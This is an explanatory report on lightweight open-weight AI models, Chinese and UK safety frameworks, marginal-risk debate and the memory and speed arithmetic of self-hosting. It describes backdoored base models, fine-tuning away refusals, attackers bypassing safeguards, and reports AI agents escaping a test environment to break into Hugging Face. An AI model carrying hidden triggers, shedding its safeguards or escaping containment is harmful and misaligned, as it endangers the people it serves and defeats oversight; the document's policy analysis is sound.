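# Lightweight open-weight AI models and the falling barriers to deploying AI

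## What open weights, small models and reasoning models are

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download and run on their own machine. Most of the AI that people use every day, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, runs in data centres under its developers' control, and users access it over the internet. For a long time the best downloadable models also needed a data centre, and those that fitted on a laptop were of little use. That has been changing since about 2025.

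In September 2025, Chinese regulators issued version 2.0 of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, which *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes as non-binding guidance. According to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), the preface attributes the revision to two unexpected advances, high-performance reasoning models and the open release of efficient lightweight models, and says the lightweight models have greatly lowered the barrier to deploying AI.

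### Weights, training and inference

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters. Current models have between a few billion and a few trillion of them. A fairly short program combines the weights with an encoded version of the user's text to predict how the text continues. These programs differ little between models. Nearly all the differences in quality come from the weights, so anyone who has a copy of the weights has, for practical purposes, the model.

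Developers find the weights by training. They start with random numbers, run the model over a huge amount of text, and repeatedly adjust the weights in the direction that would have made its predictions slightly better. They measure the text in tokens, the units a model reads and writes, each about three quarters of an English word. Willison (2026) noted in *Inkling* that the American company Thinking Machines Lab trained its first model, Inkling, on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Training on that scale takes a large cluster of specialised chips, which puts it out of reach for a small firm. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further to change its behaviour or add a skill, takes far less computing power.

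Inference means running a finished model. The model takes in the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. (Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K3* lists a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens for the company's largest model.) The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. A 300-word answer takes about 400 rounds. The developer pays for training once, but inference costs money every time someone uses the model, and users who download a model pay that cost themselves.

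Developers train reasoning models to write out long intermediate steps before they answer, which helps with mathematics, planning and other multi-step problems. These models therefore need more inference than others, and a short answer may follow thousands of unseen tokens. Kimi K3 always works this way, and users can set the effort to low, high or maximum (the default). The technique is especially useful for small models, because working longer on a question takes more time and electricity but does not require a model with more weights.

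### Closed, open-weight and open-source

People can use a closed model only through its developer's app or programming interface, which lets other software send the model requests. Because the developer keeps the weights, it can record requests, refuse some of them, close accounts or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights as a file, and anyone with the file can then run, study and alter the model.

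A developer can launch a model with closed weights and release them later. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights for 27 July. Until then, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out, developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves. Thinking Machines Lab used a similar interval for safety work. According to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the company offered that model with closed weights on 5 November and planned to publish them a week later, once outside testers had finished. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, stresses that a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

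"Open source" ought to mean more than open weights. For ordinary software, it means that the source code is public and anyone may reuse it. The nearest equivalent in AI is a model whose training data and training code are public along with its weights, so that outsiders could in principle rebuild it. Well-known releases often fall well short of that. NVIDIA's documentation of Kimi K3 lists the size of the training data and how Moonshot collected it as undisclosed. Inkling carries a standard permissive software licence, but Willison found almost nothing of interest in its training-data documentation. The Chinese research report *Open-Source AI* (2025) acknowledges that the term "open-source AI" is contested. Journalists and officials, including Chinese officials, commonly say "open source" when they mean "open-weight".

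Open-weight models can also come with conditions. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if their group's revenue passes 20 million dollars in twelve months, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026). Such terms can constrain a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but they don't technically prevent anyone who has the weights from using them.

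### What it takes to deploy a model

Deploying a model means loading its weights onto a machine with enough memory, installing inference software, connecting the model to whatever will use it (a chat window, a company's documents, a program that carries out tasks by itself) and keeping it all running. People who do this on hardware they own or rent are self-hosting. Others use open-weight models through companies that sell access to them. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison counted seven companies selling access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them charging Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written.

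The barrier to deployment has four parts: hardware, money, skill and permission.

The main hardware requirement is memory, because the machine needs quick access to the weights. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that data centres use for AI. The deployment report *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes a working installation on only sixteen Nvidia chips in two servers, with some 2,250 gigabytes of memory between them, still far more than a home computer has. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) reports on experimental software that runs a model of that size with only 25 gigabytes of working memory, but slowly. A person with modest hardware may therefore be able to run a huge model, but too slowly for practical use.

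Open models are usually free to download but not free to use (Fortune, 2026). Users pay for electricity and to buy or rent a machine, or they pay a hosting company per token. The costs can be a problem even for large firms. Uber said it had spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months.

The skill needed to deploy a model is harder to quantify. Installing K3 on sixteen chips is a job for an experienced engineer. Most official instructions assumed a newer generation of hardware, so the installation came with a written account of what had worked and what had not. At the easy end, Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* offers one-click deployment of a smaller Inkling model on rented machines.

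The provider of a closed model decides who may use it and for what. The provider can require an account and a means of payment, exclude certain countries or uses, and cut off a customer who breaks the rules.

A free download removes the need for the model provider's permission and any fee for the model itself, although people who rent machines to run the model still need a cloud company to accept them as customers. Running the model still takes the same hardware and most of the same money and skill. Kimi K3, for example, is a 1.56-terabyte download that a home computer can't usefully run. Smaller models need less hardware and cost less to run, and they are simpler to install because one machine is easier to set up than a cluster. The Chinese regulators' claim therefore depends on models being lightweight as well as open.

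### Open, small and capable

Open models can be very large. Kimi K3, a capable open model, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its mixture-of-experts design uses only 104 billion of them for any one token, which saves computation, but the full set of weights still has to be stored. Moonshot AI reports that K3 scored 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, which places it between the closed models Claude Fable 5 (92.6%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (94.1%). But the company acknowledged in its launch post that K3 trailed both of them overall.

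At the other end are models of around 30 billion parameters, such as Meta's Muse Glimmer (30 billion), Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. There is no agreed size limit for a lightweight model, but about 40 billion parameters is a reasonable working line. That is roughly what a single consumer or workstation graphics processor (GPU) can handle once engineers have compressed the weights, a step called quantisation. Dent (2026), in *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer*, reported Muse Glimmer's release in August 2026.

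Inkling 2 Mini, the newest of this group, has 26.4 billion parameters and takes up about 20 gigabytes, a little over one eightieth the size of K3's file. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes how the company's researchers took the model on a flight and had it build a playable flight simulator on a MacBook Pro with no internet connection. The laptop had 48 gigabytes of memory, more than most people's laptops have. One demonstration by a model's own makers is weak evidence of its ability, but it does show that the model fits on a laptop.

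Inkling 2 Mini solved 48.2% of the software-engineering tasks in the DeepSWE test. Four months earlier, Moonshot had reported 67.5% for K3 and 59% for the closed Claude Opus 4.8, though the set-ups were not identical, so the gap is approximate. Small models also store less factual knowledge, which depends mostly on a model's total number of weights, and better reasoning does not fix this. Inkling 2 Mini passes each token through its middle layers three times, which improves its reasoning, but Thinking Machines Lab found that the repetition did not help on tests of factual knowledge. The company instead lets the model search for missing information, which works less well without an internet connection.

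### Releases since January 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) reports that R1's ability and efficiency shocked investors, and that the chipmaker Nvidia then suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. At 671 billion parameters, R1 was far too big to run on a personal computer, but DeepSeek also released much smaller models alongside it, which it had trained on R1's outputs, a method called distillation.

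In August 2025 OpenAI followed with two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Both were reasoning models, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, and the smaller could run on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. China's regulators published Framework 2.0 about six weeks later.

Much larger models came out in the summer of 2026, starting with Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, in mid-July. Kimi K3's weights followed before the end of the month. Amazon followed on 1 December 2026 with Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters and, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*, needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre chips. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with open and closed rivals, and the results depend heavily on the test. On the public DeepSWE test, Ergo scored 74.2%, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 77.9% and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus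 5.5 71.3%. On software tasks that Amazon had kept private so that no developer could have trained on them, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3%, Ergo 65.4% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 58.6%.

Most of the releases that made headlines were not lightweight. The models that best fit the regulators' description are Muse Glimmer, Inkling 2 Mini, the smaller gpt-oss model and others of similar size, and they are clearly weaker than the much larger models released around the same time.

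### From cheap models to harm

A lower barrier to deployment is not in itself a danger. It becomes one only if a chain of four claims holds:

1. Efficient open-weight models cut the cost of running capable AI.
2. Because the cost falls, more people and organisations deploy it.
3. As they do, a smaller share of deployments runs under anyone's supervision.
4. Harm rises as a result.

*Open-Source AI*, which welcomes the trend and calls for cooperation, also credits lightweight open models with rapidly reducing the cost of training and use. Lower cost does not necessarily mean that people will deploy these models in large numbers. A closed service needs no installation, usually gives better answers, and may already be cheap enough for many users.

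Supervision depends on where a model runs. A company that hosts Ergo or K3 for paying customers can watch for abuse and filter requests, much as the developer of a closed model can. When a model runs offline on a private laptop, nobody can do this, and the only safeguards are those the developer trained into the weights. Hedlin, who argues for more American open-weight models, grants that users can often remove these easily. If most of the growth takes place on hosting companies' servers, open weights could spread widely while supervision declines only a little.

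The step from unsupervised use to harm is the most contested of the four, and a model's small size may matter less to it than its openness. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* warns that open-weight releases can lower the barrier to misuse for well-resourced actors. Such actors could probably afford a rack of servers anyway, but they benefit from a release because no provider can refuse their requests. A person with one graphics card benefits more from small size, but gets a weaker model. In both cases, the relevant measure is what researchers call marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what the same people could already have done with a search engine, an older open model or a closed model they had tricked into helping.

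## Regulators' statements: why cheap deployment is called a safety problem

### Who wrote China's framework

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI, guided the work on Framework 2.0 but did not draft it. According to the official announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, brought together research institutes and companies to write the text, which is a technical document of TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. CNCERT and TC260 are both under the CAC. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements. Alibaba publishes the Qwen models, so at least one company that releases open weights contributed to the text on their risks.

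Sheehan and Singer compare the non-binding framework to the voluntary AI risk framework that the US standards agency NIST issued in 2023, but they expect China to turn its framework into binding rules much faster. Version 1.0 is a precedent. TC260 published it in September 2024 and four months later drafted a list of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard on grading AI risks.

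Guidance can also matter before it becomes law. In a television interview about the framework's 2026 successor, Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said that regulators can use such a document as a yardstick when supervising companies, even though it is not compulsory. 华侨网 published the interview as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

### Two claims in the preface

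The drafters distinguish between two advances. In Jiang's account, reasoning models drastically increased what AI can do, while lightweight open models made it easier to deploy. If only reasoning models had appeared, regulators could have dealt with the few companies running stronger systems on their own servers. Lightweight models alone would have let many more people run AI, but it would have been fairly weak. Regulators face a harder problem when the two advances are combined, as in the small reasoning models that DeepSeek released alongside R1.

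The regulators are worried about a side effect of cheap deployment, which the state itself is promoting. The Chinese government wants businesses across the economy to adopt AI, and cheap open models help them do it. Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in July 2026 to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" (The Wire China, *Can China Keep Its AI Open?*, 2026). *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) attributes this support to a shortage of computing power, which leading Chinese AI founders say has left the country about two years behind the United States. Open models also give Chinese chipmakers something to optimise their products for.

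### Inherited defects and malicious models

Sheehan and Singer call Framework 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. It covers two of them.

One concern is that defects in a base model, a general-purpose model that others adapt, can spread to everything built on it. Suppose a base model contains a backdoor, a hidden phrase that makes it ignore its instructions. A bank fine-tunes the model to answer customers, and a software company fine-tunes it to write code. Each company changes the behaviour it cares about and leaves much of the rest alone, so the phrase may still work in both products. The companies didn't add the backdoor and may not think to look for it. Cheap models make this worse because more organisations can afford to build on the same few base models.

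The risk list in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) already included security flaws that pass from foundation models to the models built on them, but it had no entry for open-source models. Version 2.0 linked these flaws to open-source models in particular.

The other risk is deliberate misuse. The drafters warn that open-source foundation models will make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models.'" A criminal who starts from a finished model needs only to fine-tune it, for instance on examples of fraud or attack code, and train away its refusals.

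Version 1.0 already warned that AI lowers the threshold for cyberattacks and that it could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Those warnings concern the difficulty of committing a harmful act. The preface to version 2.0 refers to a different barrier, the difficulty of getting an AI system running, which can fall without making a weapon any easier to build.

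### Countermeasures and risk grades

The drafters propose one technical countermeasure for these two risks, which is to assess more thoroughly how security flaws spread from foundation models and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying. Such assessments suit the problem of inherited defects, since a bank would want to know about a backdoor, but they do very little about malicious models, because a criminal has no reason to commission one.

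Many of the framework's other measures also depend on a cooperative operator. Geopolitechs counts more than thirty pieces of advice covering a system's life, such as checking third-party tools for vulnerabilities before deployment, and keeping logs and watermarking output once the system is running. Version 1.0 also called on providers to cut features that people might abuse and to trace better what their systems end up doing. Although a hosting company can take all these steps, someone running a model on a laptop can skip them.

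The most useful measure for open models, which appears under a different heading, concerns training data. In both versions the drafters ask developers to keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of it. If this works, the model never learns the material, so removing its safeguards will not expose it. But the drafters also warn that extremists could get dangerous knowledge from systems that combine a model with retrieval, which is software that looks up documents and passes them to the model. A self-hosted model with a search tool could find some of what its developer had left out.

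Version 2.0 also introduced a way of grading risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grade depends on three factors:

- how intelligent the system is
- what people use it for
- how widely they use it

Version 1.0 had only the general idea of grading AI systems and a proposal to register those above some threshold of computing and reasoning capacity. The new scheme suits a service with a known operator and number of users, but is harder to apply to a downloadable file. One person's copy of a small model would score low on scale and probably on intelligence, while a hundred thousand copies might together deserve a higher grade that no single operator would have to act on. The scheme's three factors do not include whether the weights are public.

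### The 2026 revision

In September 2026, TC260 replaced version 2.0 with *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), whose preface does not mention lightweight open models. The preface still says that the threshold for using AI keeps falling, but it links this to products such as work assistants and phones with built-in agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). Its main concerns are now automated cyberattacks, agents that affect the physical world, and AI that improves itself.

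The new text gives less background on open models and describes the problem more exactly. Users may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and no developer can repair every copy. The drafters also criticise closed models in this entry, because their makers alone design the safeguards, under rules that outsiders can hardly audit and users cannot adjust. So the Chinese position in late 2026 is that both kinds of model have unreliable safeguards, for different reasons.

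These documents are good evidence of what Chinese officials fear. Sheehan and Singer think version 2.0 was mainly for a domestic audience, which makes it less likely to be diplomacy, partly because the regulators launched it at China's own cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations a week later. But officials may be worried about political control as well as safety. Control of political content has driven most of China's binding AI rules, and a model that runs offline is hard both to censor and to make safe.

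These statements are much weaker evidence that the fear is justified. Version 2.0 lists nearly thirty risks, among them the possibility that AI will develop self-awareness and compete with humanity for power. Inclusion shows that the drafters thought a risk worth considering, but not how likely the harm is or how much cheap open models have added to it.

### Why a release cannot be undone

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, reached similar conclusions about open models through a more technical analysis. Its *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls open-weight systems the lifeblood of open research, but explains that their risks are hard to manage because anyone can share and modify the weights without oversight, so harmful abilities can spread quickly and irreversibly.

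The difference is easiest to see by following a few ordinary problems through both kinds of model.

| Problem | Closed model | Open-weight model on a private machine |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks for help with a crime | The provider can filter the request and keep a record of it | Only the safeguards inside the weights apply, and the user can remove them |
| A user keeps breaking the rules | The provider can close the account | There is no account to close |
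| Researchers find a flaw | The developer can fix the model on its own servers for everyone | The developer can publish a new version, but old copies stay as they were |
| The model turns out to be dangerous | The developer can withdraw it | The developer can stop offering the download, but existing copies keep working |

AISI's researchers note that the developer of an open model can still slow its spread by halting downloads, and can make it obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. Both steps work best on people who meant no harm. Ordinary open-source software has the same problem with old copies, but a security flaw there usually endangers the person running the program, who has good reason to install the fix. When the flaw is that a model will help with a crime, the person running it may want to keep the old version for that reason.

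Developers can try to build safeguards that survive tampering. AISI's researchers report that current methods of training a model to resist harmful changes fail after a few minutes of further training on a few dozen examples. They put more trust in filtering the training data and in pre-release audits in which testers have full access to the weights and can alter the model as an attacker would. They describe their ratings of the techniques as best guesses.

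Nearly all of this applies to open-weight models of any size. Openness takes away the developer's control, but a cloud company can still ask someone running Kimi K3 on rented chips for identification and close their account. It can't do this to someone running Inkling 2 Mini, which is small enough to run on a laptop.

### The argument in premises

Officials rarely set the argument out in full. It can be reconstructed like this:

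1. An open release lets people run a model where no provider can watch them, and a small model lets many more people do so.
2. Some of those people want to do harm, and the model would make them better at it.
3. They can remove the safeguards that its developer trained into it.
4. The developer cannot recall the copies or repair them.
5. So the harm may become apparent only when it is too late to prevent, and the time to judge the risk is before release.

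Premise 4 is nearly true by definition. Technical work, including AISI's, strongly supports premise 3. The first half of premise 1 is hardly disputed, but the second half depends on how many people run models themselves.

Critics concentrate on the remaining premise, premise 2. If every premise is true, the argument shows only that someone should assess a model before its release. That assessment might find very little wrong, so the argument does not show that the developer should keep the weights closed.

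### The reply from marginal risk

A claim that a model makes criminals better at crime is incomplete without a comparison. Supporters of open weights therefore insist on measuring marginal risk, which is the expected harm if the developer publishes the weights minus the expected harm if it does not.

An assessor first has to name a particular threat, because "misuse" is too broad to measure. The assessor then has to identify the tools the attacker already has and the defences already in place before testing what the model adds and considering whether defenders could adapt.

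The marginal risk from open models could be small for email fraud, even though the total harm from such fraud is large and a small open model can write thousands of convincing emails. Criminals could already write these emails themselves or get a closed model to help under some pretext, and spam filters and banks' checks stop many of them whether a person or a model wrote them. For biological weapons, the marginal risk depends on what the attacker lacks. A model that repeats what is in textbooks adds little, but one that could talk an inexperienced person through the failures that usually stop such a project might add a great deal, even if hardly anyone ever tried.

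Closed models' safeguards can also be bypassed. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), from a group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reported that skilled attackers could still get past models' safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. An open model therefore helps these attackers less than it would if closed models were secure, but it still removes some obstacles. A person who tricks a closed model leaves a record with its provider, which can close the account and block the trick, and less skilled attackers may give up.

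In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, studied powerful models with widely available weights. One of the two public-safety risks it examined was that such models would make it easier for non-experts to get information about weapons. NTIA weighed the marginal risks against the benefits, but it acknowledged that researchers knew little about how well different safeguards worked, and that safeguards available only to closed models might provide significant additional protection.

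A weakness of marginal risk is that the result depends on the starting point. If each of ten successive releases raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point, an assessor who compares each model with its predecessor will approve all ten, although together they raise the chance by ten points. Similarly, when two developers are about to publish equally capable models, each can truthfully say that its release will change almost nothing because the other's is coming anyway. An assessor can avoid the first problem by measuring against a fixed date, but solving the second requires an agreement between developers or a rule that covers both.

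Bengio's group also reported in November 2025 that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that is roughly right, when a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model, governments and companies have some months to prepare before people can run something similar without supervision, which is too little time to build a defence that takes five years.

### What openness offers in return

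The case for or against a release depends on both its marginal risk and its benefits, which may include preventing harm. Supporters usually mention privacy, competition, research and defence.

A hospital or law firm can protect privacy by running a model on its own machines, because it then does not have to send its documents to anyone else. Chinese regulators have reason to value this, since version 1.0 of their framework includes the risk that officials and employees will leak secrets by typing them into AI services. Running the model in-house avoids that kind of leak, but the organisation still has to protect its own machines.

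Open models also give customers an alternative to the few companies that sell the best closed ones, and a provider cannot later raise the price of a file that the customer already has. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and others signed a joint statement in support of open-weight models in July 2026. At about the same time, nearly 200 founders of American start-ups wrote to the US government to warn against banning Chinese ones. Their concern for competition is probably sincere, but they also have a financial interest, since the founders want cheap models and Nvidia sells the chips that run them.

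Researchers benefit because they can examine the weights directly, while with a closed model they see only its answers. For example, they can test what happens when someone removes the safeguards, which is how AISI and others know that removal is easy. AISI's researchers also credit open models with wider red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults.

Hugging Face, which runs the largest public library of open models, used an open-weight model defensively after OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment broke into its systems in July 2026. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. *全球下載量破百億 中國AI大模型開源力破西方偏見*, by the Chinese state broadcaster's commentary account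 Yuyuan Tantian (玉淵譚天), adds that the team ran the model on its own machines and went through more than ten thousand attack records within hours.

Both Hugging Face and the broadcaster have an interest in telling this story, but its point is fair. Investigating an attack with a model means asking it about malicious code, and a closed model may refuse because the questions look like an attacker's. GLM-5.2 was useful because no provider controlled how people used it. That same lack of control worries AISI because it also helps attackers, so the question is whether attackers or defenders gain more.

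Openness in ordinary software has usually helped defenders more than attackers, because many people look for faults and the repairs reach most users. This may not hold for every use of AI. A defender with a good model can find and fix a software vulnerability within days. The human body can't be patched in the same way, so a model that explained a new pathogen to everyone would probably help attackers before it helped vaccine makers. Openly releasing the same model could therefore be beneficial on balance for cybersecurity but harmful for biosecurity.

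### Facts and the burden of proof

Much of this disagreement is about facts that people could check. Testers can measure how long safeguards hold and how much a given small model helps a novice with a dangerous task, compared with a search engine or a closed model. Investigators can look for self-hosted models in real crimes, but this is harder because a criminal who works offline leaves little trace. An absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence that criminals aren't using these models.

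Other parts of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same measurements, because the measurements will always be incomplete and someone has to decide in the meantime. People who stress irreversibility want the developer to show that a release is safe enough. They argue that a developer who waits can still publish next year, but can never take back a published model. Supporters of openness want anyone who would restrict a release to show that the release does harm. Delay also causes permanent losses, such as research that never gets done, and these fall on many people who would never have misused the model.

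The comparison people choose often determines who they think should have to prove that open models are safe or dangerous. Yuyuan Tantian quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the Turing Award winner, as likening large open models to nuclear weapons on sale in shops. Nobody would expect the public to prove that such a shop was dangerous. If open models are more like ordinary software, it would be odd to ask every programmer for a safety case before publishing code. Neither comparison helps much with a 30-billion-parameter model that can fix computer programs and answer some chemistry questions.

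A common compromise is to apply stricter rules to more capable models. The Centre for Future Generations proposes a tiered system in which developers must demonstrate safety before publishing more capable models. Yuyuan Tantian defends Chinese openness but accepts that, while basic abilities can be open to all, high-risk ones need access controls and safety tests. Cheung and Wang see Beijing moving toward free release for basic models, security reviews for the most advanced ones, and domestic use only for the most sensitive. Most lightweight models would presumably fall into the freest tier, because they are weaker than the largest models of the same year. But if the tiers were defined relative to the leading models, the thresholds would rise as those models improved, and small models could stay in the freest tier even after gaining abilities that would have required a review a few years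 earlier.

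## Calculations: what it takes to run a capable model on one's own hardware

A few published numbers are enough to work out whether a model fits on a given machine, how fast it will run and, from the speed, what an answer costs. The Chinese regulators wrote that lightweight models had greatly lowered the barrier to deployment, but they did not publish such a calculation. By this calculation, the barrier has fallen a long way for some people and hardly at all for others.

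### Memory for the weights

Each weight takes up a certain number of bits, and eight bits make a byte, so the memory a model's weights need is

parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. A model with 32 billion parameters then takes 64 gigabytes (GB). Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top-end gaming card with a list price of about $2,000, has 32 GB, so the model does not fit. At 4 bits per parameter the same model takes 16 GB and leaves half the card free. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters need 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits, which is the memory of 44 such cards. (K3's actual file is a little larger, at about 4.5 bits per parameter.)

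Quantising a model's weights from 16 bits to 4 means rounding them, because four bits can distinguish only sixteen values. If engineers rounded every weight to the same sixteen values, most of the small weights would become zero, so they divide the weights into small blocks and give each block its own scale. In the MXFP4 format, 32 weights share one 8-bit scale, which adds a quarter of a bit per weight, for a total of 4.25 bits.

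Rounding loses some accuracy. Knoop and Holtmann (2026) measured the loss on Nvidia gaming cards in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, a study aimed at small businesses. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B fell from 77.3% to 75.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and from 89.0% to 87.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Google's Gemma3-12B lost about four points on each. Rounding also made Qwen3-8B run 1.6 times as fast and use 41% less energy per token. For short questions, these gains seem worth the lost accuracy, though these tests would not reveal small errors that build up over a long task.

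### Memory for the text

The weights are not the whole requirement. For every token in a conversation, the model stores intermediate results, called keys and values, so that it does not have to reprocess the whole text each time it adds a word. This store grows with the length of the text:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. A head is one of the parallel units the model uses to draw on earlier text. If the 32-billion-parameter model has 64 layers with 8 key-value heads each, 128 numbers per head and two bytes per number, every token takes up about 0.26 megabytes. A text of 32,000 tokens then needs roughly 8.5 GB, which brings the total with the weights to about 25 GB and still fits on the RTX 5090. A text of 100,000 tokens, the length of a short novel, needs 26 GB on top of the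 weights and does not fit. Each simultaneous conversation also needs its own store of keys and values.

Developers can design models to need less memory for long texts. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 64 numbers, and half of those layers use only the most recent 128 tokens. The other twelve keep storing more data as the text gets longer, about 25 kilobytes per token in total. A text of the maximum length, 131,072 tokens, therefore takes 3.2 GB.

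Real software needs more memory than the formula predicts. The formula gives about 20 GB for gpt-oss-20b with four conversations of 65,000 tokens each, well within an RTX 5090's capacity, but Knoop and Holtmann needed two cards to run that load. Gemma3-12B has only about 6 GB of weights at 4 bits, but it ran out of memory on a 16 GB card when they gave it several 8,000-token documents at once. Inference software reserves memory for its own intermediate results, and it may not use every memory-saving feature of a model's design. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk to software engineers, Osman (2026) adds that a million tokens may not fit on the user's card even if the model is advertised as supporting that many.

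### Speed

To produce one token, the processor has to read every weight it uses out of memory. For a single user this reading usually takes longer than the calculation itself, which gives a simple upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Bandwidth is the rate at which the processor can read its memory. The processor has to read all 16 GB of a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits to produce each token. The RTX 5090 reads about 1,800 GB a second, so it can produce at most 112 tokens a second, which is much faster than anyone reads.

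Ordinary desktop memory is far cheaper than a graphics card's, and a computer often has more of it, but it delivers only about 90 GB a second. The same model would fit in a desktop computer with 32 GB of ordinary memory but would generate fewer than six tokens a second, which is why people who run models at home talk so much about graphics cards.

The limit also explains why the experimental software that runs K3-sized models on modest hardware is so slow. At 4 bits, K3 uses 52 GB of weights for each token. If a computer has to fetch them from a solid-state drive at 7 GB a second, each token takes more than seven seconds and a 300-word answer takes about 50 minutes. K3 also generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so the full wait could be most of a day. Software can save some of this time by keeping the most frequently used weights in memory, but hardly enough to make the model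 useful for conversation.

### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts model can generate text faster by reading only some of its weights for each token. Each layer of gpt-oss-20b contains 32 blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component, called a router, that scores them for each token. The layer runs only the four highest-scoring experts. In total, the model stores 20.9 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion of them for any one token.

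The model's file size can be estimated from its published parameter counts. The experts hold 19.1 billion parameters at 4.25 bits each, which is 10.2 GB. If the remaining 1.8 billion stay at 16 bits, they add 3.6 GB, for a total of 13.8 GB. OpenAI lists the file at 12.8 gibibytes (13.7 GB), which is close to this estimate and small enough that 16 GB of memory is sufficient.

By the same method, gpt-oss-20b requires the processor to read about 3.7 GB per token. An RTX 5090 could therefore generate at most around 485 tokens a second, compared with about 140 if the model used all its weights for every token. The difference matters more on cheap hardware. Running from ordinary desktop memory, the model could reach 24 tokens a second, which is comfortable for chat, so people without a gaming card can use it.

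As with K3, all the weights still need storing, because the router may call on any expert for the next token. GLM-5.2, the model with which Hugging Face investigated its break-in, uses 40 billion parameters per token but has 744 billion in total, and Osman describes running it on a server with eight workstation cards. Someone whose main constraint is memory may do better with a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token. Osman compares two of Alibaba's models. Qwen 3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion per token. The newer Qwen 3.6-27B is dense, so it uses more parameters per token, but it has a fifteenth as many to store and runs on a single RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020. It beats the larger model on some coding tests and loses to it on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. (Osman runs a company that helps customers host their own models, and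 gives few details of the set-ups.)

### Distillation

Quantisation and mixture of experts reduce the resources needed to run a given model, while distillation produces a smaller one. The best-documented case of distillation is the set of small models that DeepSeek released alongside R1. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company made them.

DeepSeek trained R1 mostly by reinforcement learning. The model tried problems with known answers, a program checked its answers, and training strengthened whatever had led to correct ones. DeepSeek then used a partly trained version of R1 to write about 600,000 worked solutions, keeping only those with correct answers, and added some 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks. It fine-tuned six existing open models on this collection, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. These small models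 learned to continue text the way R1 had, without any reinforcement learning of their own.

| Model | Weights at 4 bits | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.75 GB | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3.5 GB | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4 GB | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
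| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7 GB | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
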